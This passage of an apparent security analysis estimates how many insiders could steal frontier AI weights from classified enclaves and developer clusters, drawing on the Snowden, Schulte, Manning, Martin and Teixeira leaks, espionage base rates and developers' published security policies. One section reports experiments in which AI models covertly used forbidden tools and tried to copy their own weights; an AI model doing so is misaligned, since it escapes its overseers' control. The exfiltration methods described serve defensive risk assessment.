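A million is about four-fifths of everyone who had access to Top Secret material in 2019. Cossa was speaking at a conference and may have counted loosely, for example by counting people with several accounts more than once. If he was roughly right, though, requiring an account excludes relatively few people at the Top Secret level. It excludes a much larger proportion at the Secret level, where a large share of eligible people have no access.

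Need to know should be the next limit on access, but nobody publishes how many people meet it. There may be no such number, because someone has to judge need to know for each person and each piece of information. Investigators found that people on JWICS often skipped this judgement. Some staff believed that a clearance and an account entitled them to look at anything they could find on the network, according to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023).

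There is also no public figure for how many people can log in to any enclave that holds frontier weights. The group that matters here is the people with accounts on the machine where the weights are stored. Any such figure would have to separate them from the much larger group of users who only send the model questions.

The best available number for system administrators comes from the NSA. According to a Reuters report in The Fiscal Times, the agency had about 1,000 of them in 2013 and planned to cut about 90 percent after Edward Snowden, who had been one, leaked its files. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General audited how the NSA had tightened its security, and found that before the leak the agency hadn't known how many privileged users it had. A privileged user is anyone with more rights than normal work requires, so the term covers more people than "system administrator".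 Officials had tracked these users in a manually kept spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. After the leak, the NSA withdrew these rights from many users and made them reapply with a justification. The number of privileged users then rose steadily, but the government blacked out the figures before it released the audit.

The final step is to copy the file onto something portable. Takai and Ferguson testified that the Pentagon had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet machines. The remaining machines were under strict controls, such as kiosks that required two people. Where the department had installed its new security software, each write triggered an immediate report. The 12 percent figure is a share of machines in 2011 and doesn't show how many people could use them.

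The NSA approves certain people, called data transfer agents, to move data on removable media. It didn't know how many of these agents it had either, because the list had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leak. In January 2014 everyone who wanted the role had to request approval again, and the number of approved agents grew over the following year. The auditors pointed out that one person could be both a privileged user and a data transfer agent. That is the combination that matters most for weights, because such a person could read the file and take it out of the building.

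This sequence leaves out some people who could steal weights. A technician who replaces failed disks needs physical access to the servers but perhaps no login. The auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four NSA sites they visited, including the agency's large data centre in Utah. Encryption is the main protection against someone who pulls a drive from a rack, as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

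These figures describe different networks in different years, so they can't be multiplied together, but they give a sense of scale. If about 1,000 administrators could run all of the NSA's networks, a single enclave with one cluster should need only a few dozen, plus some hardware technicians and the developer's or cloud supplier's engineers. More than one enclave probably holds frontier weights, so the national total could be in the hundreds. An estimate based on the four million cleared people would be too high by a factor of thousands.

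### Why administrators can open files they have no reason to read

The need-to-know rule dates from a time when people had to ask someone for a document. Under the 1995 executive order that governs access, the person who holds the information decides whether the person who wants it needs to know it. The Air Force investigators concluded that this no longer works well when so much information is online. When someone opens a file on a server, nobody asks why they want it, and the server checks permissions that somebody had to set in advance.

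Administrators can reach files on a classified network from the inside. On an ordinary Linux server, the operating system checks a user's permissions each time a program tries to open a file. The main administrator account, called root, bypasses most of these checks and can change everyone else's permissions. Administrators need this access to back up other people's files, move them off a failing disk, restore them after a crash and remove the accounts of staff who leave. They don't need to understand what is in the files to do these jobs, but the same access would let them copy a file for a spy.

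The Air Force investigators who examined Jack Teixeira's leak drew the same distinction, writing that IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it but don't need the intelligence on it. Teixeira, a young technician, seems to have read intelligence websites much as any other JWICS user could. So two separate weaknesses can undermine need-to-know limits. Ordinary accounts may have too much access, and administrator accounts have access to nearly everything. An enclave can fix the first weakness for weights quite easily by giving ordinary users no permission to read the file, but the second is much harder to fix.

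Encryption only partly protects weights from insiders. An administrator without the key can't read an encrypted file, but to run the model, the server has to obtain the key, decrypt the weights and load them into its chips' memory. Anyone who controls the server can usually get the key or read that memory. Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, is meant to prevent this.

Another partial remedy is to divide administrators' powers, so that someone who resets passwords doesn't automatically control the storage servers. The auditors agreed that by the end of 2014 the NSA had sorted its privileged users into three tiers, with rights that depended on their tasks. But they also found that the NSA had not fully introduced software to monitor privileged users, and had not extended its stronger login checks to all of its high-risk administrators. The agency replied that no single measure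 could remove the threat, that it relied on layers of defence, and that its progress in a short time was "a good news story". The audit is ten years old, and the NSA may have closed these gaps since.

Software that assigns access rights by role also has limits. Takai and Ferguson expected it to let the Pentagon keep a financial analyst, for example, away from large amounts of intelligence. But they thought it would be hard to sort people into roles and decide what each role should see, and that a general intelligence analyst would still need access to enormous amounts of data. Weights are easier to restrict than intelligence reports because they are a single file that hardly anyone needs to read, and a short list of names can cover everyone who does.

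### Who does this work

The clearest public description of a junior post with access to a top secret network comes from the Air National Guard, a part-time reserve force that the states share with the federal government. Teixeira was a "Cyber Transport Systems Apprentice" at a Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. Airmen in that field look after network equipment such as routers, cabling and encryption devices, and "apprentice" is the Air Force's title for someone who has finished initial technical school and is still learning on the job. He was an airman first class, the third lowest of nine enlisted grades. He enlisted in September 2019, passed his top secret background check 21 months later, and started full-time federal duty in October 2021.

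On the night shift in his unit, a crew of three had the top secret facility to themselves when no intelligence missions were running. They mainly checked that the heating and air conditioning worked and answered the phones. One of them could spend hours alone in another part of the building doing maintenance. Nothing controlled or monitored what they printed, and the investigators concluded that any of them had ample opportunity to print large amounts of material undetected.

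Inspectors gathered the views of 199 members of the wing, and 80 percent thought its security training was ineffective, partly because it was squeezed into one annual day with many other compulsory subjects. Supervisors also knew less about their staff than one might assume, because units don't routinely receive the details of their members' background checks.

A network technician at a Guard base may have no administrator rights over any server that runs AI, and the known locations of frontier weights are laboratories and large cloud regions. The example still matters because the same level of clearance covers a senior engineer at a data centre and a 21-year-old on a night shift, and each organisation decides who gets administrator rights. Junior enlisted staff could well help maintain an enclave at a military base.

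Contractors are more likely than Guard members to be near weights. The NSA's system administrators in 2013 included both agency staff and contractors, according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013). The supplier's cleared engineers presumably do much of the maintenance in a classified cloud region, and a developer such as OpenAI may have cleared engineers there too. These people are probably better paid and more experienced than an airman first class, but they may have much greater rights over the machines. No public source gives their number.

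Some of this work is now moving to AI agents. In 2013, Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, wanted to automate most of its administrators' jobs because machines were "probably better" at tasks such as transferring data and securing networks. Unlike an ordinary script, an agent chooses its own steps. In a June 2026 memo for the safety lab Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues argued that the government should treat AI models on classified networks as potential insiders. They note that most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", and so may not cover a model with the same access. In experiments, models have covertly tried to use forbidden tools, and have tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't show what a model will do in normal use, and they give no example of an agent with administrator rights over the machine that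 holds its own weights. Behind an air gap, an agent would still need a person to carry the file out. A more immediate worry is that anyone who can instruct an agent with administrator rights could use those rights. A junior analyst, for example, might persuade it to copy a file that the analyst's own account can't open. The memo recommends testing agents in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if an agent evades both.

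### A million-user network and a single supercomputer

JWICS began as a network for the intelligence agencies and has spread well beyond them. The Department of War's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh* reports that by September 2019 the DIA was overhauling it for what the agency's deputy director, Suzanne White, called an expanded mission, and that White said it might extend to more parts of government. With so many users, the network can't rely on keeping bad people out. An official quoted by the DIA argued that JWICS had to move from protecting the network to protecting the data.

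If a model runs in an enclave on JWICS, up to a million people might in principle be able to send it questions, but only the enclave's administrators can open the weights. The weak point is whatever the enclave shares with the rest of the network. If it uses the network's central login service, an administrator of that service may be able to reset an enclave administrator's password and log in as them. A shared backup system may hold its own copy of the weights, and a shared system for distributing software updates can install programs on the enclave's servers. Each shared service therefore increases the number of administrators who could reach the weights, and some of them may not appear on the enclave's access list.

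A laboratory supercomputer such as Venado can avoid most of this. It can have its own login service, storage and administrators, and the laboratory can approve each user by name for a specific project. Need to know then works roughly as intended, because someone decides whether a person needs access before that person gets an account. There can be few enough administrators for a manager to know them all.

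Users of a supercomputer are much closer to the weights than users of a chatbot on JWICS, because they log in to the machine and run their own programs on it. If the laboratory offers the model as a service and keeps the weights under a separate account, researchers can use the model without having permission to read the file. But if they want to fine-tune the model, their programs usually need to read it. Supercomputers also routinely move terabytes of simulation data between storage systems, so an internal copy of a 2 TB file might not look unusual.

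On balance, a separate machine with its own administrators should expose weights to far fewer insiders than an enclave that relies on JWICS for its logins and backups. The size of the difference at Los Alamos depends on who can read the weights directory on Venado, and the laboratory has not made that information public.

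## What have cleared insiders taken, and how often?

Cleared insiders have taken anywhere from a few hundred pages to at least 180 GB, and in two cases may have taken more data than a 2 TB weights file would hold. Investigators have publicly identified three or four of these insiders a year in a cleared workforce of about four million. That rate is probably much too low for the people who look after frontier weights, because it counts only those who were caught and because most of the workforce never handles anything a foreign government would pay millions for.

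### Five cases

Much of the public evidence on how much one person can take from a classified network comes from five thefts that came to light between 2010 and 2023.

| Person | Job and access | Amount | Route out | Unnoticed for | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst; ordinary user of SIPRNet | Over 700,000 documents, probably a few GB | CDs, then a memory card | Nearly 5 months | An online acquaintance told the authorities |
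| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor; administrator, later analyst | About 1.5 million documents | Gathered on a network drive, then removable media | Nearly 11 months | He left the country and newspapers published |
| Harold Martin | IT contractor at several agencies | Six boxes of paper; devices first put at 50 TB, later much less | Paper and digital copies kept at home and in his car | Nearly 20 years | A security company passed on odd messages |
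| Joshua Schulte | CIA developer; for a time a server administrator | 180 GB to 34 TB | Copied backups, then sent them from home | 10½ months | WikiLeaks published |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard IT technician | Hundreds of pages | Typed up, later photographed | About 15 months | Pictures spread online |

None of them had to break in from outside. They all had a clearance and an account, and everyone except Manning worked in computing.

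### Documents leave by the gigabyte

Pistillo and colleagues note that Manning had authorised access to classified files as an analyst in Iraq. She was 22 and needed no special rights, because SIPRNet gave a great many ordinary users access to the files. She copied military logs from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and sent them to WikiLeaks. The Guardian, which published some of the cables, put their size at 1.6 GB of text. That is less than a thousandth of the size of a 2 TB weights file, yet the leak was one of the largest of government documents up to that time.

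Teixeira took much less. His main job was to maintain and fix his intelligence wing's classified workstations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He ran hundreds of searches unrelated to that job, typed what he found into the chat platform Discord, and later posted images of the documents themselves. A few hundred such images would take up perhaps a gigabyte.

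Blocking USB ports doesn't stop a person from copying secrets by hand or with a camera, but those methods are useless for stealing weights. Printed as text, 2 TB of weights would fill more than a billion pages, and a thief would need nearly all of them because a model with most of its numbers missing doesn't work. A document thief, by contrast, can stop at any point and still have something valuable.

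Snowden's theft is closer in size. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes how he worked at the NSA's site in Hawaii from July 2012:

1. He ran two ordinary download tools that the agency already kept on its networks for administrators, and gave them lists of internal web addresses to copy.
2. He used his administrator rights to search other employees' network drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details.
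3. He collected the files on his own network drive.
4. He moved them off the network through a type of workstation that had its own hard drive and a gap in its monitoring.

None of this required advanced computer skills, according to the committee. When he changed jobs in March 2013, his new desk had no such workstation, so he drove twenty minutes after hours to use his old one.

A fellow administrator noticed how full Snowden's drive was, and Snowden replied that he was downloading software patches, which was part of his job. The NSA also had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but his copying didn't trigger them because he routinely moved large amounts of data between servers.

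The report has many critics, and Snowden denies its conclusions. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) covers some of the objections. The committee did not directly interview Snowden or his colleagues. But much of the dispute is about his motives and character, while the account of the copying rests largely on the NSA's own reconstruction. The total of 1.5 million documents is less certain. The committee called it an estimate when it published the report, and emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a blogger's notes on the text, points out that a fifth of the documents were blank.

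Nobody has published the size of Snowden's collection in bytes, so any figure is a rough guess. If the average document had ten pages, the collection would contain 15 million pages. Prosecutors in the Martin case estimated about 10,000 pages with images per gigabyte, and the CIA's figures for the Schulte case imply about 64,000 pages of plain text per gigabyte. At those rates, Snowden's documents would come to between 230 GB and 1.5 TB. He may therefore have moved data equal to a good part of a weights file over most of a year.

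### Two cases that may have reached terabytes

The largest figure in this field comes from Martin's case, but it is unreliable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* says that from 1993 to 2016 he worked for at least seven companies that assigned him to government agencies. Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (2019) reports that he was in the NSA's hacking unit for a time. He admitted taking secret material from the late 1990s until his arrest in August 2016.

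The 50 TB figure comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), in which prosecutors argued that Martin should stay in jail. They estimated that the dozens of computers, drives and discs agents had seized held that much data in total. They added that the authorities still had to review the data to find out where it came from and whether it was classified. Much of it could have been his own.

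Security Affairs' *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stealing classified data* omits the qualification and describes the haul as at least 50 TB of classified defence data. But Federal Times' *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents* reports that Robert Hur, the chief federal prosecutor in Maryland, said the estimate had come down significantly. No revised figure seems to be public.

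Even a tenth of the original estimate would be 5 TB, the size of two and a half weights files. Spread over 20 years, that is about 1 GB per working day, which is easy to carry and hard to notice. Frontier weights lose much of their value within a year or two, so a thief would have to work much faster. Martin's case is therefore only weak evidence that anyone can take 2 TB in a month, though it is good evidence that someone can take classified material home for decades.

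Schulte's theft is a better comparison, because he took a large digital archive in one evening. He wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and for a while helped administer one of the servers that held them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* sets out the sequence from evidence at his trials. (The sentence also covered other crimes.)

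In March 2016, managers moved Schulte, a CIA developer, to another branch after he feuded with a colleague. In April he used his administrator rights to give himself back the control he had lost over a project. The CIA noticed, warned him, and took administrator rights away from the developers. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on one server, and removing his rights didn't close it. On 20 April, after the other developers had gone home, he used that session to restore his access, break into the backups and copy the development archives. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer and had wiped its drives by 5 May. WikiLeaks began publishing them as Vault 7 in March 2017.

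The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that Schulte stole between 180 GB and 34 TB. Investigators couldn't narrow the range because nobody had been monitoring what users did on that network. For a 2 TB weights file, that would be equivalent to anything from 9 percent of the file to 17 full copies.

Later evidence may point towards the middle. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* recalled trial testimony that Schulte had tried to make sure 1 TB of data transferred properly and had wiped two 1 TB drives. A blog comment is a poor source for this figure, but a terabyte would fit with a copy of the backups and the equipment he had at home.

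The network was classified and fully accredited, and it met the CIA's requirements at the time. Yet users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely, and the task force found no effective controls on removable media. An insider could easily steal weights from an accredited enclave with the same weaknesses.

One part of the CIA's store seems to have survived. The "Gold" folder held the finished versions of all the tools and took up several terabytes. The task force assessed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it, for three reasons:

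- the folder had better protection than the rest;
- WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer ones in the folder would have been easier to exploit;
- its size "made it harder to export".

This is the closest public case to a theft of weights, since the folder was a single valuable store, about the size of a set of weights, on a classified network. A skilled insider with administrator rights was close to it and apparently left without it. But size was only one of the reasons, and the task force was inferring what WikiLeaks had from what WikiLeaks had published. Schulte may also have left the folder alone because he was in a hurry.

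### How the thefts came to light

The government did not discover any of these thefts through its systems flagging the copying. Manning confided in a hacker, Adrian Lamo, who reported her. Snowden's employer started looking for him when he didn't return from leave, and told the NSA's security office on the day the first article appeared. According to Security Affairs, Martin attracted attention when the Russian security company Kaspersky passed on messages he had sent in August 2016. The government discovered Schulte's and Teixeira's thefts when the material circulated in public.

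People around the thieves had often seen warning signs. The CIA caught Schulte misusing his access rights before the theft. Teixeira's superiors told him twice to stop taking notes on intelligence or making "deep dives" into it. The Air Force inspector general found that some members of his unit knew about his behaviour and deliberately didn't report all of it to security officials. According to ABC News' *Classified Documents Leak*, the Air Force later disciplined 15 people, and the Pentagon said it would tighten controls on classified information. Agents also found a 2007 letter from Martin to his co-workers that called them "clowns" and criticised their computer security, though it isn't clear whether he ever sent it.

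When a leaker publishes stolen material, the owner learns of the theft. But a thief who sells weights to a foreign intelligence service has every reason to keep quiet, and so does the buyer. The CIA's task force wrote that if Schulte had given the agency's tools to a hostile state and nobody had published them, the agency might still not know about the loss. It said the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's "mission systems", which operational units ran themselves outside the central IT department.

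In 2016 the CIA had good monitoring on its main office network but had not extended it to the system that held its most sensitive software. A weights enclave could easily end up with the same gap, because the people who want the model are specialists with unusual hardware and urgent work, and they may well run the enclave themselves.

### A base rate

The standard count of American spies comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre that studies personnel security. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), Katherine Herbig examined 209 people who had committed espionage or related offences over those 69 years:

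$$\frac{209 \text{ people}}{69 \text{ years}} \approx 3.0 \text{ people per year}$$

The five thefts above should count too, as should that of Nghia Pho, an NSA employee who took secret files home. Six cases over the 14 years from 2010 to 2023 add about 0.4 a year. Some of the six may already be in the PERSEREC count, which makes the total slightly too high. With about four million cleared people, the rate is:

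$$\frac{3.5 \text{ people per year}}{4{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9 \text{ per million per year}$$

The division is crude because the number of cleared people has gone up and down since 1947, and some of the 209 had no clearance. But detected theft by cleared people would still look very rare after any reasonable correction.

Now apply the rate to an enclave where 50 people could copy the weights:

$$50 \times 0.9 \times 10^{-6} = 0.000045 \text{ per year}$$

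This is one theft every 22,000 years. Nobody should believe that number.

The figure of 0.9 per million is too low partly because it includes only people whom investigators caught and the public heard about. Martin went undetected for nearly two decades, so a list compiled in 2015 would have omitted him. Prosecutors may also drop a case rather than discuss secrets in court. At least one large theft from the NSA has no known thief. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to advertise the agency's hacking tools. Investigators suspected Martin, but prosecutors never charged him with it or linked him to the group, and the government has never said publicly who took the tools. The thief may have been an insider or a hacker, but the base rate excludes the theft in either case. The figure is therefore a minimum, and the count of known cases can't show how far above it the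 true rate lies.

The average also covers people with very different levels of access. Most of the four million cleared people have access to nothing a foreign service would take much trouble to get. Spies look for people who can reach something valuable, so the rate among those with exceptional access should be much higher than average.

The NSA's administrators allow a rough check. Snowden was one of about 1,000 when he carried out his theft. Assume that the number had been steady for ten years and that he was the only one:

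$$\frac{1 \text{ theft}}{1{,}000 \text{ people} \times 10 \text{ years}} = 100 \text{ per million per year}$$

That is more than 100 times the general rate. For an enclave with 50 such people, it implies a risk of 0.5 percent a year, or about 5 percent over a decade. The estimate relies on one event, at an agency that stands out because the event happened there, so the true figure could be a tenth as high. It could also be several times higher, because the estimate leaves out undetected thefts.

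Large payments might raise the rate of insider theft further. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow over more than two decades, received about $1.4 million in cash and diamonds. In August 2025 a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, of selling ship manuals and other information to a Chinese intelligence officer for about $12,000. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of times what Hanssen received, so a buyer could offer one administrator $20 million for the weights and still pay far less than the cost of training. There is no historical data on how cleared people respond to offers that large, because hardly any secret has had such an obvious market price.

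An agency can choose and monitor 50 people much more carefully than four million. For an enclave of 50, a reasonable estimate of the risk of insider theft seems to be 0.1 to 5 percent a year. The low end assumes good screening and monitoring, and the high end assumes that a foreign service is actively recruiting. Both ends are judgements, and the evidence would support a wider range.

### How stolen personnel files help recruiters

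A foreign intelligence service that wants to recruit an insider has to find out who has access and which of those people might agree to help. Two breaches of government personnel records have made both easier.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, announced that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the others were their spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

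The clearance application asks about debts, drug use, arrests, past addresses, and relatives and friends abroad because these might expose a person to pressure or temptation. A recruiter can use the same answers to choose an approach that may work, such as offering money to an applicant with large debts or threatening an applicant's parents in China.

The second breach, at the Defense Manpower Data Center, came to light in September 2026. The center keeps more than 60 million records on troops, civilian staff, contractors, veterans and their families. ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026) reports that the breach exposed the data of 2.76 million living people and 294,000 dead ones, including Social Security numbers and job details. A small number of unauthorised users had access from October 2025 until July 2026. Cluley's *Pentagon personnel database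 breach exposes personal data of millions* (2026) reports that the data was unencrypted and the weakness was in a file-sharing system. The breach went undetected for about nine months, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (2026).

A recruiter could use the two sets of records together. The Pentagon's are recent and include job details, which could help narrow three million names to a few thousand people who run computer systems. Social Security numbers then make it easier to match those people with credit records and other stolen data. For older staff, the recruiter could also check OPM's files, which contain extensive personal detail. Those files are more than a decade old, so a 25-year-old administrator would appear in them only as someone's child, if at all.

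This may overstate the damage. Defence officials had found no evidence of misuse by late September, and they haven't named the intruders, who could be criminals interested in identity fraud. A job title such as "systems administrator" also doesn't show that someone works on an enclave with frontier weights. But a recruiter who already knows the site, for instance from a press release about a supercomputer, needs only a list of the people who work there.

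At about the same time, hackers also broke into the job application website of the FBI, which investigates spying inside the United States. ABC News reports that the bureau was assuming the hackers had every employee's personal information.

### Do people who leak documents resemble people who would steal weights?

Model weights would arguably have had little appeal for most of the insiders in the famous cases, because a two-terabyte file of numbers reveals no wrongdoing and is dull to read. Manning and Snowden said they wanted the public to know what the government was doing. Teixeira wanted to impress his friends. Schulte wanted revenge, according to prosecutors, and Martin's lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder.

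The objection works quite well against using leaks to predict how often someone will want to steal weights. It works less well for Schulte, since publishing an organisation's weights would be an effective way to take revenge on it. Some people also believe powerful models should be free for everyone, and one of them might leak weights for that reason.

Skill makes less difference than one might expect. Snowden used standard tools and a plausible excuse. If nothing in the hardware limits the transfer, a storage administrator would find it easier to copy one large file than to collect 1.5 million small ones. Schulte's theft was more technical, but it depended on an open session that his managers had overlooked.

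Having to find a buyer is an obstacle for insiders who want to sell secrets. A leaker can send files to a journalist or post them online, but a seller has to contact a foreign government and risks being caught doing so. Prosecutors say this is how the FBI learned of Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. They allege that in 2025 he wrote to a friendly foreign government offering secrets, then copied some out by hand for an undercover agent posing as its representative. Insiders mostly avoid this obstacle if a foreign intelligence service approaches them first, as one probably would for frontier weights.

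The leaks show how much a person with legitimate access can remove before anyone notices, and motive has little effect on that. People like Hanssen and Wei, who sold secrets to a state, are better guides to motive.

An insider can expose secrets without wanting to sell them. Pho removed "massive troves" of secret material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. He said he had wanted to work at home to improve his chances of promotion. Hackers then appear to have stolen files from his home computer, although emptywheel notes that the government never formally claimed he had caused a hostile power to get them. An engineer who took weights home to finish some work would give foreign hackers the same opportunity, on a machine with no air gap.

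## How well do developers protect their own clusters?

Leading developers can probably keep most criminals away from their weights, but not the best state hackers. Anthropic says this is true of itself and every other frontier developer. Insiders have taken other secrets from AI companies, and a hacker once got into OpenAI's internal messages, but nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights. Chinese companies appear to have copied some of what these models can do without the weights.

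### Why a developer's cluster is easier to attack from outside

A developer's cluster can't have an air gap, because it serves customers over the internet. Separate programs check a customer's login, screen the request and run the model, and a flaw in any of them could let an attacker get one step closer to the weights. Once inside, the attacker can work from abroad, sending commands and collecting files.

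A popular model also needs more chips than one site can supply, so the developer copies the weights to many data centres, often ones that belong to other companies. Anthropic sells access to Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In its risk report for February to July 2026, the company warned that its exposure grows as new computers come online at providers whose security is at different stages of development, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic is also building its own data centres, and in October 2026 it added their physical security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals (Anthropic, 2026).

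The software on these clusters changes every day. Any change can accidentally introduce a vulnerability, and an attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop, or an open-source package the engineers rely on, may be able to add one deliberately. Fast change also lets a developer fix flaws much sooner than an enclave can, but even a few hours' delay may be too long for a server that faces the internet.

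Outsiders can also gain access through a developer's suppliers. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to several models for about two weeks before Anthropic noticed, and they used one of its most closely guarded models, Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached the weights, as ai.rud.is recounts. The most important protection worked, since the contractors could ask the model questions but not copy it.

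State hackers have broken into some of the companies that now hold frontier weights. Google disclosed in January 2010 that it had lost some intellectual property in an attack from China. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, disclosed in 2024 that Russian state hackers had read senior managers' email and accessed some of its source code. Both companies have large, experienced security teams, and younger AI companies have had much less time to build theirs.

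### Which attackers the developers expect to stop

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, groups protections into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic applies the third level, ASL-3, to its strongest models. It introduced ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described it in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, although the two cover similar attackers.

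The ASL-3 rules aim to make Anthropic "highly protected" against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. They don't cover states that build a new chain of attacks for one target. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still treated such attacks as out of scope, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop them. That statement is useful evidence about Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, but weaker evidence about its competitors, whose systems it can't inspect.

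Until 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would have to strengthen its security as its models improved. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under the old version the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026 and separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

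Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes protection against state-backed thieves in its recommendations for the industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than past ones, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. For automated research, it plans to fund ambitious security research projects and keep central records of all critical development work. Anthropic (2026) describes no return to the old promise in its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

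Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of building models within two years that would have triggered the old requirement. He saw no plausible way to stop state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or offering the models only in very limited settings. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake, since other developers would carry on.

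Someone who disagrees with Karnofsky about the pause can still accept his estimate of the difficulty, because he had watched the company try to prepare. He did have a reason to present the old goal as unreachable, since he was defending the decision to drop it. But RAND had no such reason, and it also thought that companies acting alone could not reach the top of its scale.

The other leading developers have published less, and some of the statements below are more than a year old.

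| Developer | What it has said about protecting weights | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protects against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies (2026) | States with new, targeted attacks; insiders with access to the weights |
| OpenAI | Its security programme is "designed to protect" against threats from insiders to nation states (2026) | Names none |
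| Google DeepMind | Security for Gemini 2.5 aligned with RAND's SL2 (2025) | Organised criminals and states, going by RAND's definitions |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state (2025) | States, by implication |
| Meta | Limited access and protection against hacking for models it considers high-risk (2025) | Names none |

OpenAI's statement sounds the strongest, but it describes the programme's purpose and gives no success rate. The company made it in October 2026 after an employee's arrest, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, lists types of security control but does not rate the company on RAND's scale.

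Google's security is probably much better than its statement suggests. The statement sounds the weakest because SL2 only has to stop lone professionals with small budgets. Google's Frontier Safety Framework matches a RAND level to each dangerous ability. In early 2025 it recommended SL2 for a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. "Aligned with SL2" therefore means that Google thought it had met the level its framework recommended, not that a better-funded attacker would succeed. Google has released newer models since then, so the statement is a poor guide to how it protects Gemini 4.

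Nearly every large developer now has some policy on securing its model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such provisions in 11 of the policies it examined. These provisions are only promises, and no outsider has published tests of how well any of these companies would withstand an attack by a state. SL3 seems a fair guess for the best-protected developers' security against outsiders, one level below the guess for a small top secret enclave. Some developers may be at SL2.

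In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could feasibly isolate its networks within one to two years. By October, it said it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows its staff down, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes didn't include matching physical security. Even if this work succeeds, the copies of Claude that serve the public will still need an internet connection.

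### How many staff can reach the weights

No leading developer seems to publish how many people could copy its weights. These people include engineers who run the clusters, some security staff, researchers whose work requires direct access, and some technicians and administrators at the cloud companies. A large developer with several sites and suppliers could plausibly have hundreds of them, compared with perhaps tens for a small enclave. The figure for developers is a guess, and one with good controls could have far fewer than hundreds.

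In 2024 Anthropic described how it planned to limit access to its model weights. Nobody would keep permanent, powerful access. An engineer who needed access would give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would then expire. Researchers would get tools that let them use a model without reading the file that contains its weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights on its systems that would trigger an alarm if anyone touched them.

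The August 2026 report lists ten controls now in place at Anthropic, including two-person approval, a rule that only approved programs may run, and a new login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six. Still, if the controls work as described, they are considerably better than those on the CIA network that Joshua Schulte stole from in 2016.

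The control that Anthropic worked on most was a limit on outgoing data. It can be very effective. Suppose a group of servers produces 10,000 tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes each. It needs to send out only 40,000 bytes a second. At that rate, a 2 TB file would take

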